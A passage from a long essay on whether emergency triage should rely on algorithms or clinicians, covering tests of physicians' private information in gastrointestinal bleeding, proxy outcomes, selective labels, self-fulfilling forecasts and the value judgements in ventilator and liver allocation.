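In the simulation, the algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67, but the expert's prediction contains a little information about $U$ that the algorithm's lacks. Someone could subtract $\text{sign}(X)$, which is $+1$ when $X$ is positive and $-1$ when it is negative, from the expert's prediction and add a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction. The error would then fall to about 1.21, lower than either achieves alone.

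In a real hospital nobody can observe $U$, so the test works indirectly. Its null hypothesis is that the physician's decision and the patient's outcome are independent given $X$:

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X.$$

Once you know the nine inputs, also knowing whether the physician admitted the patient doesn't help you predict what will happen. The test has four steps.

1. Find pairs of patients who have the same values on all nine inputs.
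2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' admission decisions and leave their outcomes as they were.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled records, and repeat the whole shuffle 1,000 times.
4. Work out how often the shuffled records contain as few errors as the real ones. That share is, in effect, the p-value.

If the physicians have no private information, their choice of which of two identical patients to admit is arbitrary, and swapping the decisions should reduce errors about as often as it increases them. Only pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ are informative, and most pairs don't meet that condition.

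In 1,000 identical pairs, swapping the physicians' two decisions would have raised the number of errors in 42 pairs and lowered it in 2. So the physicians admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44 informative pairs. Coin tosses would be right in about 22, and the chance of their being right in 42 or more is below one in ten billion. The published p-value is given only as "below 0.001" because 1,000 shuffles cannot establish anything smaller.

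The result doesn't depend on the relative harm of a missed patient and a needless admission, because each harmful swap creates one of each. It also held when patients were matched in different ways. Pairing them by total score gave 36 swaps against 3. Pairing them by their original blood tests, pulse and blood pressure, without first sorting these into bands, gave 36 against 6, though no two patients then matched exactly. Exact matches matter because loose ones can make the test report expertise that doesn't exist. This happened every time in a simulation where the expert had no private information and every case was paired, however poorly the pairs matched.

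The effect is statistically significant but small. If the physicians had chosen at random within these 1,000 pairs, they would have made about 40 more errors among 2,000 patients, an increase of two percentage points in the error rate. The physicians admit so many people that they rarely use whatever they know to send one of two similar patients home.

Alur and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not enough to justify automation. That is right if a hospital can combine the physicians' information with the score. If it must choose between the physicians and the score, the 42 pairs don't show which to use, and it has to go back to weighing the consequences of each kind of error.

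### Patients an algorithm cannot tell apart

Physicians add something on average, but a hospital also needs to know which patients to send to them. A follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), tried to find out. It sorted 2,893 of the same patients into 669 groups whose members had identical inputs. Most groups contained only a handful of people, too few to judge the physicians on.

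Their solution was to form larger groups whose members are not identical but might as well be, as far as prediction is concerned. Take some class of models $F$ that a hospital could realistically use. A group of patients $S$ is indistinguishable if, for every model $f$ in that class,

$$|\text{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so the condition means that within the group no available model has much success at separating the patients who will do badly from the rest. If the physician's decisions still vary with the outcome inside the group, the physician is contributing something that those models can't.

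Suppose ten patients look alike to every model and five will have an adverse outcome. A model can do no better than give each a 50% risk, for a mean squared error of 0.25. A physician admits six of the ten, including all five who will have an adverse outcome. A forecaster who knows this can assign a risk of five in six to the admitted patients and zero to the others, which cuts the error to about 0.08. The paper proves that the improvement is at least $4\,\text{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})^2 - 2\alpha$. In the example, the covariance between outcome and admission is 0.2, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.16 if $\alpha$ is zero. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, present the same approach for prediction in general and report that the cases where human judgement helps can be identified in advance.

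For the bleeding patients, the researchers chose models that sort them using at most three successive yes-or-no questions about the nine inputs and the score. This produced seven groups, and the physicians' decisions still carried information within them. Adding those decisions to the forecasts lowered the mean squared error on 724 new patients from 0.144 to 0.136, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

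The more practical result is a set of rules a hospital can choose from. For each of the seven groups, it can admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the physician decide, which makes $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible rules. One of the two rules the researchers highlight admits everyone in the group with a predicted risk of at least 90% and leaves all other patients to the physicians. It automates 7.6% of decisions without changing any of them, because the physicians had admitted all of those patients, but it would guard against future lapses.

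Under the other rule, the physicians decide only for the group where their judgement adds most, and 86% of decisions are automated. This rule catches 97.4% of patients who have an adverse outcome, against 99.7% for the physicians alone, and needlessly admits 53.6% of the others, against 77.0%. By the same arithmetic as before, it does better than the physicians unless a miss is worse than about 14 needless admissions. The researchers warn that it may be unsuitable for real use, because under guidelines such rules should catch at least 99% of adverse outcomes.

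There are other reasons to be careful with this rule. The 724 patients probably included about 300 with an adverse outcome, so the difference between 97.4% and 99.7% is about seven people. The researchers also chose the best rules using the same patients they measured them on, which makes those rules look better than they are. In the full set of patients, admitting everyone with a score above 2 caught 97% and needlessly admitted 57%, with no physician input. Consulting physicians about the group where they help most seems to have improved the results only a little.

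### Can admission create the adverse outcome?

The test assumes that a physician's decision doesn't change the outcome used to judge it, but here it might. Two patients, Ann and Ben, could have identical inputs and slowly oozing ulcers that would heal without treatment. The physician can't tell who is at higher risk, so he or she tosses a coin, admits Ann and sends Ben home. A specialist examines Ann's stomach, sees the ooze and closes it with a clip. Ben's ulcer heals by itself. The records now show urgent treatment for Ann and no adverse outcome for Ben, so the physician appears to have got both right. The physician would have appeared just as skilful if the coin had landed the other way.

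The same problem affects the table of rules. Some of the 113 patients whom the "above 7" rule would have missed may, like Ann, have had a recorded treatment they didn't need. The physicians' sensitivity of 0.99 is also helped by counting a patient they sent home as a miss only if the patient died or came back to the same health system.

Alur and colleagues acknowledge the assumption, but argue that emergency physicians can't confirm their own predictions because a gastrointestinal specialist usually decides on treatment. In the follow-up they add that admitting a patient doesn't change how severe the condition is at the time. Both points are fair, but the specialist can treat only patients who are in the hospital, and the recorded outcome is treatment rather than severity.

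*Timing of Endoscopy for Acute Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding* suggests that earlier endoscopy by itself leads to more treatment. The trial randomly assigned high-risk patients to have an endoscopy either within 6 hours of seeing a specialist or between 6 and 24 hours after. Doctors treated a bleeding point in 60.1% of the urgent group and 48.4% of the other, but 30-day mortality was no lower in the urgent group. The trial doesn't measure the effect of admission, but a patient whom the physician sends home will usually wait longer than 24 hours.

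The effect of admission itself could easily explain part of the 42-to-2 result, but probably not all of it. About 3% of the patients whom the physicians discharged had an adverse outcome. If the same was true in the matched pairs, and the physicians chose at random whom to admit, then about 39% of the admitted patients in those pairs would have to have had an adverse outcome to produce a ratio of 42 to 2. An increase from 3% to 39% seems too large for admission alone to cause in patients who were otherwise alike.

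More records of the same kind would not settle the question. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to student advising at Georgia State University, where experts are supposed to change the outcome. They call an action expert only if it helped, the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm lacked, and it helped because of that choice. They prove that inputs, actions and outcomes alone can never establish all three, because an adviser with real insight and one without it can produce exactly the same data.

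They dealt with this problem by reading the advisers' notes. One adviser had learned that a student could not walk far and built a timetable from nearby classrooms, which no administrative record would have suggested. Researchers could read physicians' notes on the informative pairs in the same way. If the note on an admitted patient mentions a blood thinner and the note on the matched patient at home doesn't, that is evidence of the physician's insight. A hospital could also randomise admission among borderline patients, but only those for whom staying and going home seem equally safe.

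### Could software have the missing facts too?

Even if the physicians do have private information, it is private only in the sense that the nine Glasgow-Blatchford inputs don't capture it, and those inputs don't include the patient's age. Older people are more likely to die after a serious bleed, and physicians may well admit them more readily, so some of the 42 correct choices could come from knowing the patient's age. The test shows that no algorithm restricted to the nine inputs, however sophisticated, could capture what the physicians know, but it doesn't show whether an algorithm with more inputs could.

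A review, *Machine learning in the assessment and management of acute gastrointestinal bleeding*, describes 14 observational studies of models that used between 4 and 50 variables and generally performed well. *A Clustering-Based Machine Learning Approach for Mortality Prediction in Gastrointestinal Bleeding* reports on a 16-input model tested on 7,166 patients at a health system not involved in its development. The model's AUC for death within 30 days was 0.882, compared with 0.768 for the Glasgow-Blatchford score. This comparison somewhat favors the new model, because the Glasgow-Blatchford score is not especially good at predicting death, as Oner and colleagues also found. Extra inputs need not mean extra typing, because hospitals can build models into the electronic record, as Shung, Chan and colleagues note in *Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based Machine Learning Model*.

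None of these comparisons shows whether physicians would still add anything to the larger model, but Alur and colleagues' test could. A researcher would pair patients to whom the larger model gives the same risk and check whether physicians still admit the right one. If a result of 42 to 2 shrank to something like 12 to 10, most of the physicians' private information would have been ordinary data that nobody had given the algorithm.

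Blood thinners are a harder case than age because, as Alur and colleagues point out, the prescription may be missing from the electronic record, particularly if the patient has had little contact with the health system. Patients then have to be asked, but software can do this instead of a physician, before they reach the desk. Bontrup gave decision models only a patient's demographics, main complaint, risk factors and answers to questions about warning signs, and the best model recognised emergencies with an AUC of 0.87. The best models were weaker on full triage, agreeing with an existing triage algorithm in 56.1% of 10,000 real cases.

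Language models can also look for mentions of a blood thinner in free text or ask about it in conversation. The main doubt is how well they use what they find, since the models Srirag and colleagues tested tended to stick with the patient's first complaint. A study in *Science* gave AI tools and physicians information from real emergency charts and asked for likely diagnoses. Headlines said AI had beaten emergency doctors, but *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, from the Substack newsletter youcanknowthings, objects that this claim relied on two physicians, neither of them an emergency doctor. And if a fact is in the chart only because a clinician thought to ask about it, a model that reads the chart depends on the clinician for that information.

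A clinician can pick up information that a patient doesn't state clearly. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, says that triage systems can be good at identifying someone at risk of a heart attack but fail the woman who says she is "just off". Basu worries that software will rate how ill a patient is by how well she describes her illness in terms it recognises. The words "just off" are a poor input for a model, but they give a nurse reason to look more closely. The nurse might notice that the woman is sweating, or ask her husband whether she is usually this quiet.

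People may not in fact look more closely. Basu also cites figures from the 21 Californian hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, where nurses did the triage. They under-triaged patients on high-risk medications 30% more often, and patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often. Part of the gap may arise because these patients are more likely to turn out critically ill, but their medications and intensive care stays were in the chart, and triage did not make full use of them. Basu doesn't object to software as such, and calls in the essay's title for better training rather than the software's removal.

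The woman who feels "just off" also shows the limits of the argument from private information. If the nurse types "sweating, unusually quiet according to husband" and a model takes that into account, the hospital still needs the nurse as an observer, but it could let the model decide. Private information is a reason to keep a human decision-maker only if the clinician can't pass it on, either because there is no time to write it down or because it is an impression they can't put into words. An experienced nurse could still rate "I'm worried about this patient" on a scale from 1 to 5, which would capture some of these impressions.

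### Broken legs and false exceptions

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. A formula predicts that a professor is very likely to go to the cinema tonight, but then you learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would set the prediction aside, because broken legs are too rare to show up in the formula's data and so it doesn't account for them.

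The example is persuasive because the broken leg and its effect on the evening's plans are both certain. Most private information in triage is weaker. How strong it must be to change a decision depends on the forecast and the threshold. If a sign is $k$ times as common among patients who will have an adverse outcome as among those who won't, it multiplies the odds of that outcome by $k$. Suppose the hospital admits anyone whose risk is above 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A patient with a forecast of 2% has odds of 1 to 49. A physician who notices a sign with $k$ above $49/19$, or about 2.6, should admit the patient.

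Overruling the formula to send a patient home is much harder to justify. A patient with a 40% forecast has odds of 2 to 3. To bring those below 1 to 19, the physician would need a reassuring sign nearly 13 times as common among patients who will be fine as among those who won't. So where misses are much worse than needless admissions, a moderate worry can justify admitting someone the formula would send home, but a physician needs something close to a broken leg to send home someone it would admit.

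These sums assume that the sign is new information. If a physician thinks a patient looks unwell because of a fast pulse, which the score already includes, treating that impression as a separate reason counts the pulse twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses such mistakes mathematically. Seeing an algorithm's output could never make a person who combined everything perfectly do worse, though it would help less the more it overlapped with what the person already knew. If people do worse with an algorithm than without one, they must be combining its output with their own knowledge badly. Balakrishnan and colleagues, whom Schechtman and colleagues cite, found that people often rely on the algorithm too much when their own insight is more valuable and too little when it isn't.

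Meehl came to think that clinicians see too many cases as exceptions to a formula. He, Dawes and Faust argued in 1989 that when clinicians are free to depart from a formula, they make more mistaken corrections than good ones.

There is little direct evidence on whether this holds in triage. In a 2024 study, Alur and colleagues found that physicians' decisions were informative about patients with scores just above and just below the discharge threshold, where departing from the guideline is most tempting. But physicians can still depart from a guideline too often, even when their departures are informative. Overall, their departures from the "above 1" rule avoided about 4 misses per 1,000 patients and added about 52 needless admissions. Useful exceptions may become rarer as models receive more of the information clinicians have, which would fit the Mount Sinai result, where nurses' predictions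 added little to the model's.

Even if the useful exceptions disappeared, Alur and colleagues would not take that as a recommendation to automate. They caution that there are "often normative reasons to prefer human decision makers", such as accountability and interpretability. Those reasons don't depend on their statistical result. The daughter would have just as strong a claim to an answer about her father's wait if the physicians had chosen correctly in only 22 of the 44 pairs.

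## What can a comparison of accuracy fail to measure?

The comparisons so far have mostly left untested two assumptions that the accuracy argument depends on: that the algorithm predicts the right outcome, and that a better prediction leads to a better decision. The argument's third premise, that acting on the better prediction gives patients better outcomes, can be false even if the algorithm predicts better than every clinician in the hospital.

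### Predicting the wrong outcome

Developers can train a model only on recorded outcomes. If nobody recorded the outcome that matters, they train the model to predict a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity used in its place. US health systems used a model trained this way to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. This process is slower than emergency triage, but it also rations scarce care by a risk score.

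*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the model at a large academic hospital, using the records of 43,539 White patients and 6,079 Black patients. The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. By that measure, it treated the two groups about equally. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

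The model did not use race as an input. The gap arose because care for Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, this raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

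A doctor who ranked these patients perfectly by illness would probably have predicted their costs less accurately than the model did. The obvious remedy is to predict something closer to illness, though choosing which outcome to predict is partly a moral decision. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that the researchers cut the bias by 84% when they retrained the algorithm on patients' biological data.

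According to *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), proxies used in emergency triage, such as admission to hospital or intensive care, depend partly on how patients respond to treatment and on each hospital's resources and practices. The paper compares the Emergency Severity Index levels nurses assigned with what later happened to 10,000 admitted patients, and treats level 3 or 4 as correct for anyone who never needed intensive care. By that standard, nurses rated 54.5% of those patients too urgently. Some of them may have avoided intensive care because a nurse got them seen quickly.

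### Outcomes that past care has changed

Even death can be a misleading outcome to predict if some patients received much better care than others. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with real patients.

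Another system in the project, which produced human-readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission would send home the kind of patients intensive care had been saving.

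Suppose 20% of patients with asthma would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. A model fitted to the records will rank the patients with asthma as safer, because their recorded death rate is 5% rather than 10%. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because those with asthma would have gone to intensive care too. The 5% forecast would become wrong if doctors relied on it to send patients with asthma home.

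The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they did not use the network on patients because they could not see what else it might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have recommended sending them home.

### Patients whose outcomes nobody sees

Many diagnoses enter the record only if a doctor orders a test. Because of this problem, known as selective labels, the data contain outcomes only for patients whom someone chose to test or treat, and those patients differ from the rest.

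In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, from emergency patients who later had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive procedure for examining the heart's arteries. Among such patients, the models predicted who would get a stent or bypass within ten days with AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits that were not followed by catheterisation or a stress test. There, the AUCs for predicting a major cardiovascular event within 30 days were between 0.381 and 0.478. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so the models tended to rank patients who had an event as lower risk than patients who did not.

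Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and 50 of them have a dangerous heart condition that an ECG can't detect. Doctors use symptoms and blood tests to decide whom to catheterise, and they choose 40 of those 50 and only 20 of the other 950. Two thirds of the catheterised patients therefore have the condition, compared with about 1% of the rest. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and 300 of them have a heart condition. If doctors catheterise half of this group regardless of other signs, the rate is 30% among both those catheterised and those not. A model that learns only from catheterised patients will treat a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one, which is correct for those patients but badly wrong for everyone else.

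Changing what the model was trained to detect largely solved the problem. The researchers trained another model on patients at a Chinese hospital to detect a blocked coronary artery, which tends to show on an ECG. Its AUC among the untested American patients was 0.709, compared with 0.310 for a model for unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG. A cardiovascular event within 30 days is an imperfect sign that doctors missed something, but the blocked-artery model did well on the same measure.

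Stopping treatment can hide outcomes too. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest. Nobody can know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors limited or withdrew life support or something else, such as organ failure, intervened. Models with similar AUCs on the other 1,068 patients could give substantially different forecasts for these 1,429. A hospital that chose the model with the best AUC would learn little about which forecasts to believe for these patients, who most need them.

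### Forecasts that come true because staff act on them

A hospital that monitors a model's accuracy after it starts using it can still miss these problems. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows why with an example. A medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour grows, and offers radiotherapy only to patients with the longest expected survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

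The table adds invented numbers to their example, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 70 | 70 |
| AUC of the survival model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Under the new policy, twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises. The model had ranked patients with fast-growing tumours as likely to die sooner, and the policy makes that ranking more accurate by increasing early deaths among them.

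The reverse can also happen. If a model predicts a dangerous illness and staff prevent it in time, the prediction counts as a false alarm, and the AUC can fall because the model helped prevent the illness. Good calibration doesn't show that a model helps patients either. The paper proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it made no difference, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment has no effect. These proofs cover a simple case, with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real departments are more complicated, but a good AUC after deployment is still poor evidence that patients are better off.

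### The patient at highest risk may gain least

Triage usually gives priority to patients at high risk, which saves the most lives only if those patients also gain the most from treatment. Let $Y_0 = 1$ if a patient would have the bad outcome without treatment, and $Y_1 = 1$ if the patient would have it with treatment. The expected benefit for a patient with features $x$ is

$$b(x) = P(Y_0 = 1 \mid x) - P(Y_1 = 1 \mid x).$$

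A standard risk model estimates at best the first term.

Suppose Carl and Dina both need the one free intensive care bed. Carl's chance of dying is 40% without the bed and 38% with it. Dina's is 20% without it and 8% with it. Carl is at twice Dina's risk without the bed, but it would cut his chance of dying by 2 percentage points and hers by 12. Across 100 such pairs, a department that always gave the bed to the patient at higher risk would save about two lives, even if its forecasts of risk were perfectly accurate. Giving the bed to the patient with more to gain would save about 12.

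The admission rule from the first section needs the same correction. Under that rule, the hospital admits a patient when the risk exceeds $C/(C+M)$, which assumes that admission always prevents the bad outcome. If admission sometimes prevents it and never causes it, the hospital should compare $b(x)$, rather than the risk, with that threshold. At the earlier threshold of 5%, Dina qualifies for admission but Carl does not, although both of their risks are far above 5%.

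Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the health systems in their study made the same simplifying assumption, that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. A hospital can still treat the sickest first, but it needs a moral reason to do so, because this may not save the most lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that estimate the effect of treatment directly. These are harder to build, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without an intensive care bed. Clinicians face that difficulty too. A doctor who says that a patient is too ill to benefit from intensive care is at least estimating $b(x)$, though the estimate may be wrong.

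### Moving a model to another hospital

A model can also fail at a new hospital because the hospital keeps records differently. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero when the rate was normal or not measured. At a hospital that records every patient's heart rate, most patients would have a rate unlike any in the training data.

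The best-known failure of this sort is a sepsis model from Epic, which sells hospital record systems. Many hospitals were already using the model when Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it independently in 2021 and found that it performed poorly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a model's measured accuracy can also drop because its alerts lead to early treatment. A low AUC alone does not show whether the model predicts poorly or its alerts are prompting early treatment.

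More recent tests elsewhere have had mixed results. The blocked-artery model from China still ranked American patients usefully, and the 16-input bleeding model described earlier also did well outside the setting where it was developed. But the three ECG models failed even within a single hospital when the researchers also considered patients whom doctors had not tested.

A model's performance at a new site is hard to predict when the patients differ and selective labels hide some of their outcomes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes experiments on intensive care records in which an outcome was visible only if a clinician had ordered the relevant laboratory test. Methods that corrected for only one of these problems could misestimate the model's performance, and so could simple combinations of the corrections. A hospital considering a model therefore needs to follow up its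 own patients, including those its doctors would not normally test.

### Can a less accurate model give better results?

When staff use a model's output to make decisions, patients' outcomes depend on how staff use it as well as on how accurate it is. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that a less accurate model can therefore produce better health outcomes if clinicians understand it. The paper replies to the philosopher Alex London, who calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless something offsets the risk to patients.

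A comparison of accuracy can fail to measure whether people act on an algorithm's advice. People tend to reject that advice even after seeing the algorithm perform well, which is called algorithm aversion. Studies find this more often when users are experts in the field and when they regard the algorithm as opaque. Suppose an opaque model flags 90 of 100 critically ill patients, but nurses act on only two thirds of its warnings, so 60 patients get urgent care. If an interpretable model flags 80 of the same patients and nurses act on 90% of its warnings, 72 get urgent care.

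The gap in how often nurses act is an assumption, and Hatherley and colleagues offer no trial that measures it. They claim only that this can happen under some conditions, so their disagreement with London is partly about who has to produce the evidence. They also doubt that generating explanations for an opaque model would solve the problem, because such explanations only approximate what the model does and often leave a lot out.

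A weakness of this argument for keeping a human decision-maker is that the opaque model does worse only because nurses ignore its warnings. A defender of full automation could propose acting on all of them, which would get urgent care to 90 patients.

The pneumonia project gives a reason for interpretability that still applies under full automation. Someone who can read a model may notice that it treats asthma as protective and correct this before any patient is harmed. Caruana and colleagues built a readable model using data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, which displays the effect of each factor as a graph. It also treated asthma as lowering risk, but an expert could redraw that graph. Interpretability may not reduce accuracy either. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method. Hatherley and colleagues cite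 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who thinks the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth.

### Do clinicians have the same faults?

Clinicians also learn from selective labels, since an emergency doctor who sends someone home with chest pain may never hear what happened next. Doctors don't reliably spot a bad proxy either. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could consult each patient's records but corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who eventually joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar risk scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

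Sometimes an algorithm exposes a fault in the human standard. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, discuss a scale for grading knee arthritis on X-rays that dates from the 1960s and was based on a White British population. The scale explains little of the extra pain that Black and poorer patients report in the United States. An algorithm that Pierson and colleagues trained on patients' reports of pain explained much more of it.

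Doctors make self-fulfilling predictions too. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, who is 62 and in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect a very poor recovery. After talking to his family, they withdraw life support, so nobody will find out if the forecast was wrong.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths in which limits on treatment might have hidden a chance of recovery. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put that chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all the experts did. Most of these estimated chances were small, but knowing that the patients had died may have made the experts more pessimistic.

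Other evidence is more reassuring about doctors. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. No patient with two or more unfavourable test results within 14 days had a good outcome. But only 33 patients had good outcomes, so the study could easily have missed an error rate of a few per cent.

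Hospitals rarely audit their clinicians for faults like these, although researchers are finding ways to do it. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes training a language model to imitate a department's past triage decisions, then changing the sex in a patient's record to see whether the predicted triage level changes. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) presents a way to estimate risk among people who were never tested. The paper applies it to cancer and identifies flaws in how the health system had chosen whom to test.

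### When do these faults favour a human decision?

The remedy for most of these faults is a better model or better evidence. Developers can replace a bad proxy, and a hospital can test a model on its own patients before relying on it. The hospital needs a randomised trial to deal with self-fulfilling forecasts and the gap between risk and benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. That would show whether the model helps clinicians, but some departments would have to let the model decide to test the accuracy argument itself.

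The case for keeping a human decision-maker is stronger when the model lacks information that doctors use to choose whom to test. In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues tried to correct for selective testing by giving some patients more weight than others. Weights based only on the model's inputs did not prevent the reversal, but weights that also reflected the doctors' additional information did. A doctor who knows the patient's symptoms and blood results should not defer to a model that has only the ECG. This reason no longer applies if the model receives those facts and performs well on untested patients.

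Human decisions also produce evidence that can be lost under a fixed rule. Doctors disagree, so some patients with a poor forecast get treated anyway, and researchers can learn from what happens to them. Shen and colleagues cite a method by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses such differences between decision-makers to evaluate algorithms. If software refused radiotherapy to everyone with a fast-growing tumour, researchers could no longer learn from treated patients whether radiotherapy helps them. A hospital could preserve this evidence by treating some of those patients at random, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as it used the software.

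## Which value judgements does triage contain?

The accuracy argument assumes that triage should aim for the best outcomes for patients. Even a hospital with perfect forecasts would have to decide which outcomes are best, and people who agree on every forecast can disagree about that.

### Three patients and one ventilator

Elsa, Farid and Grace have severe pneumonia, and their hospital has one free ventilator. Suppose the forecasts in this table are exactly right.

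| | Chance of surviving without it | Chance of surviving with it | Years left if the patient survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa, 70 | 10% | 80% | 10 |
| Farid, 25 | 50% | 90% | 55 |
| Grace, 48 | 2% | 30% | 30 |

The ventilator would raise Elsa's chance of survival by 70 percentage points, Farid's by 40 and Grace's by 28. Multiplying each gain by the patient's remaining years gives 7 expected life-years for Elsa, 22 for Farid and 8.4 for Grace. Four common principles lead to different choices about who should get the ventilator.

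| Principle | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Elsa | Farid | Grace |
| Save the most life-years | Farid | Grace | Elsa |
| Treat the worst off first | Grace | Elsa | Farid |
| Hold a lottery | Equal chances | Equal chances | Equal chances |

Across 100 such groups, always choosing Elsa would save 70 lives, always choosing Farid 40, and always choosing Grace 28. A lottery would save about 46. But always choosing Farid would gain 2,200 life-years, compared with 700 for Elsa.

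Someone who puts the worst off first thinks Grace has the strongest claim because she will almost certainly die without help, even though the ventilator probably won't save her. People who think all three have an equal claim to be saved, whatever their odds, would favour a lottery. The hospital can't settle the matter by counting how many principles favour one patient over another, because Elsa beats Farid on two of the three rankings, Farid beats Grace on two, and Grace beats Elsa on two.

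The principles are also vaguer than their names suggest. If being worst off means having lived the fewest years, Farid is worst off, not Grace. Segal's *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* lists social usefulness as a further option, which might favour whichever of the three is a nurse.

### How ventilator protocols combined the principles

In 2020 many US hospitals prepared for this choice by adopting protocols that combined several principles. A model policy by Douglas White and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh gave patients points, and those with fewer points had higher priority. A patient got one to four points based on the SOFA score, which measures how badly six organ systems are failing and was used to estimate the chance of surviving the acute illness. A serious chronic condition that would shorten the patient's life added two points, or four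 if it would probably be fatal within a year. Younger patients won ties, and a lottery settled any that remained.

The points set an exchange rate between saving lives and saving life-years. A patient in the mildest SOFA band with serious heart disease gets three points, as does a patient two bands worse with no other illness, so the policy counts the heart disease as equal to two bands of organ failure. No amount of data on ventilated patients could show that this rate is right.

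New York's 2015 guidelines avoided this trade-off by aiming only to save the most lives. They gave no weight to long-term life expectancy and used a lottery to choose between patients with equal chances of survival. Of the two patients who tie under the Pittsburgh policy, the one with heart disease would go first in New York.

### Where values enter an algorithm

A triage algorithm contains the same sort of choices, but they look technical. Its developers choose which outcome to predict. Two models can both be accurate and free of faulty proxies but still serve different aims, because predicting deaths in hospital suits the aim of saving lives, while predicting patients' remaining years suits the aim of saving years of life.

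The developers also choose how far ahead to look. The ventilator does most for Elsa if the hospital counts survival over the next 30 days, but for Farid if it counts survival over the next 50 years. The time horizon is probably the easiest of these choices to mistake for a minor detail. The threshold is a value judgement too, as it was for the bleeding patients.

### The UK liver score

UK hospitals used to offer donated livers by region and, within each transplant centre, to the neediest patients. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs the country's transplant system, introduced a national ranking for most livers from brain-dead donors. NHSBT expected the change to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

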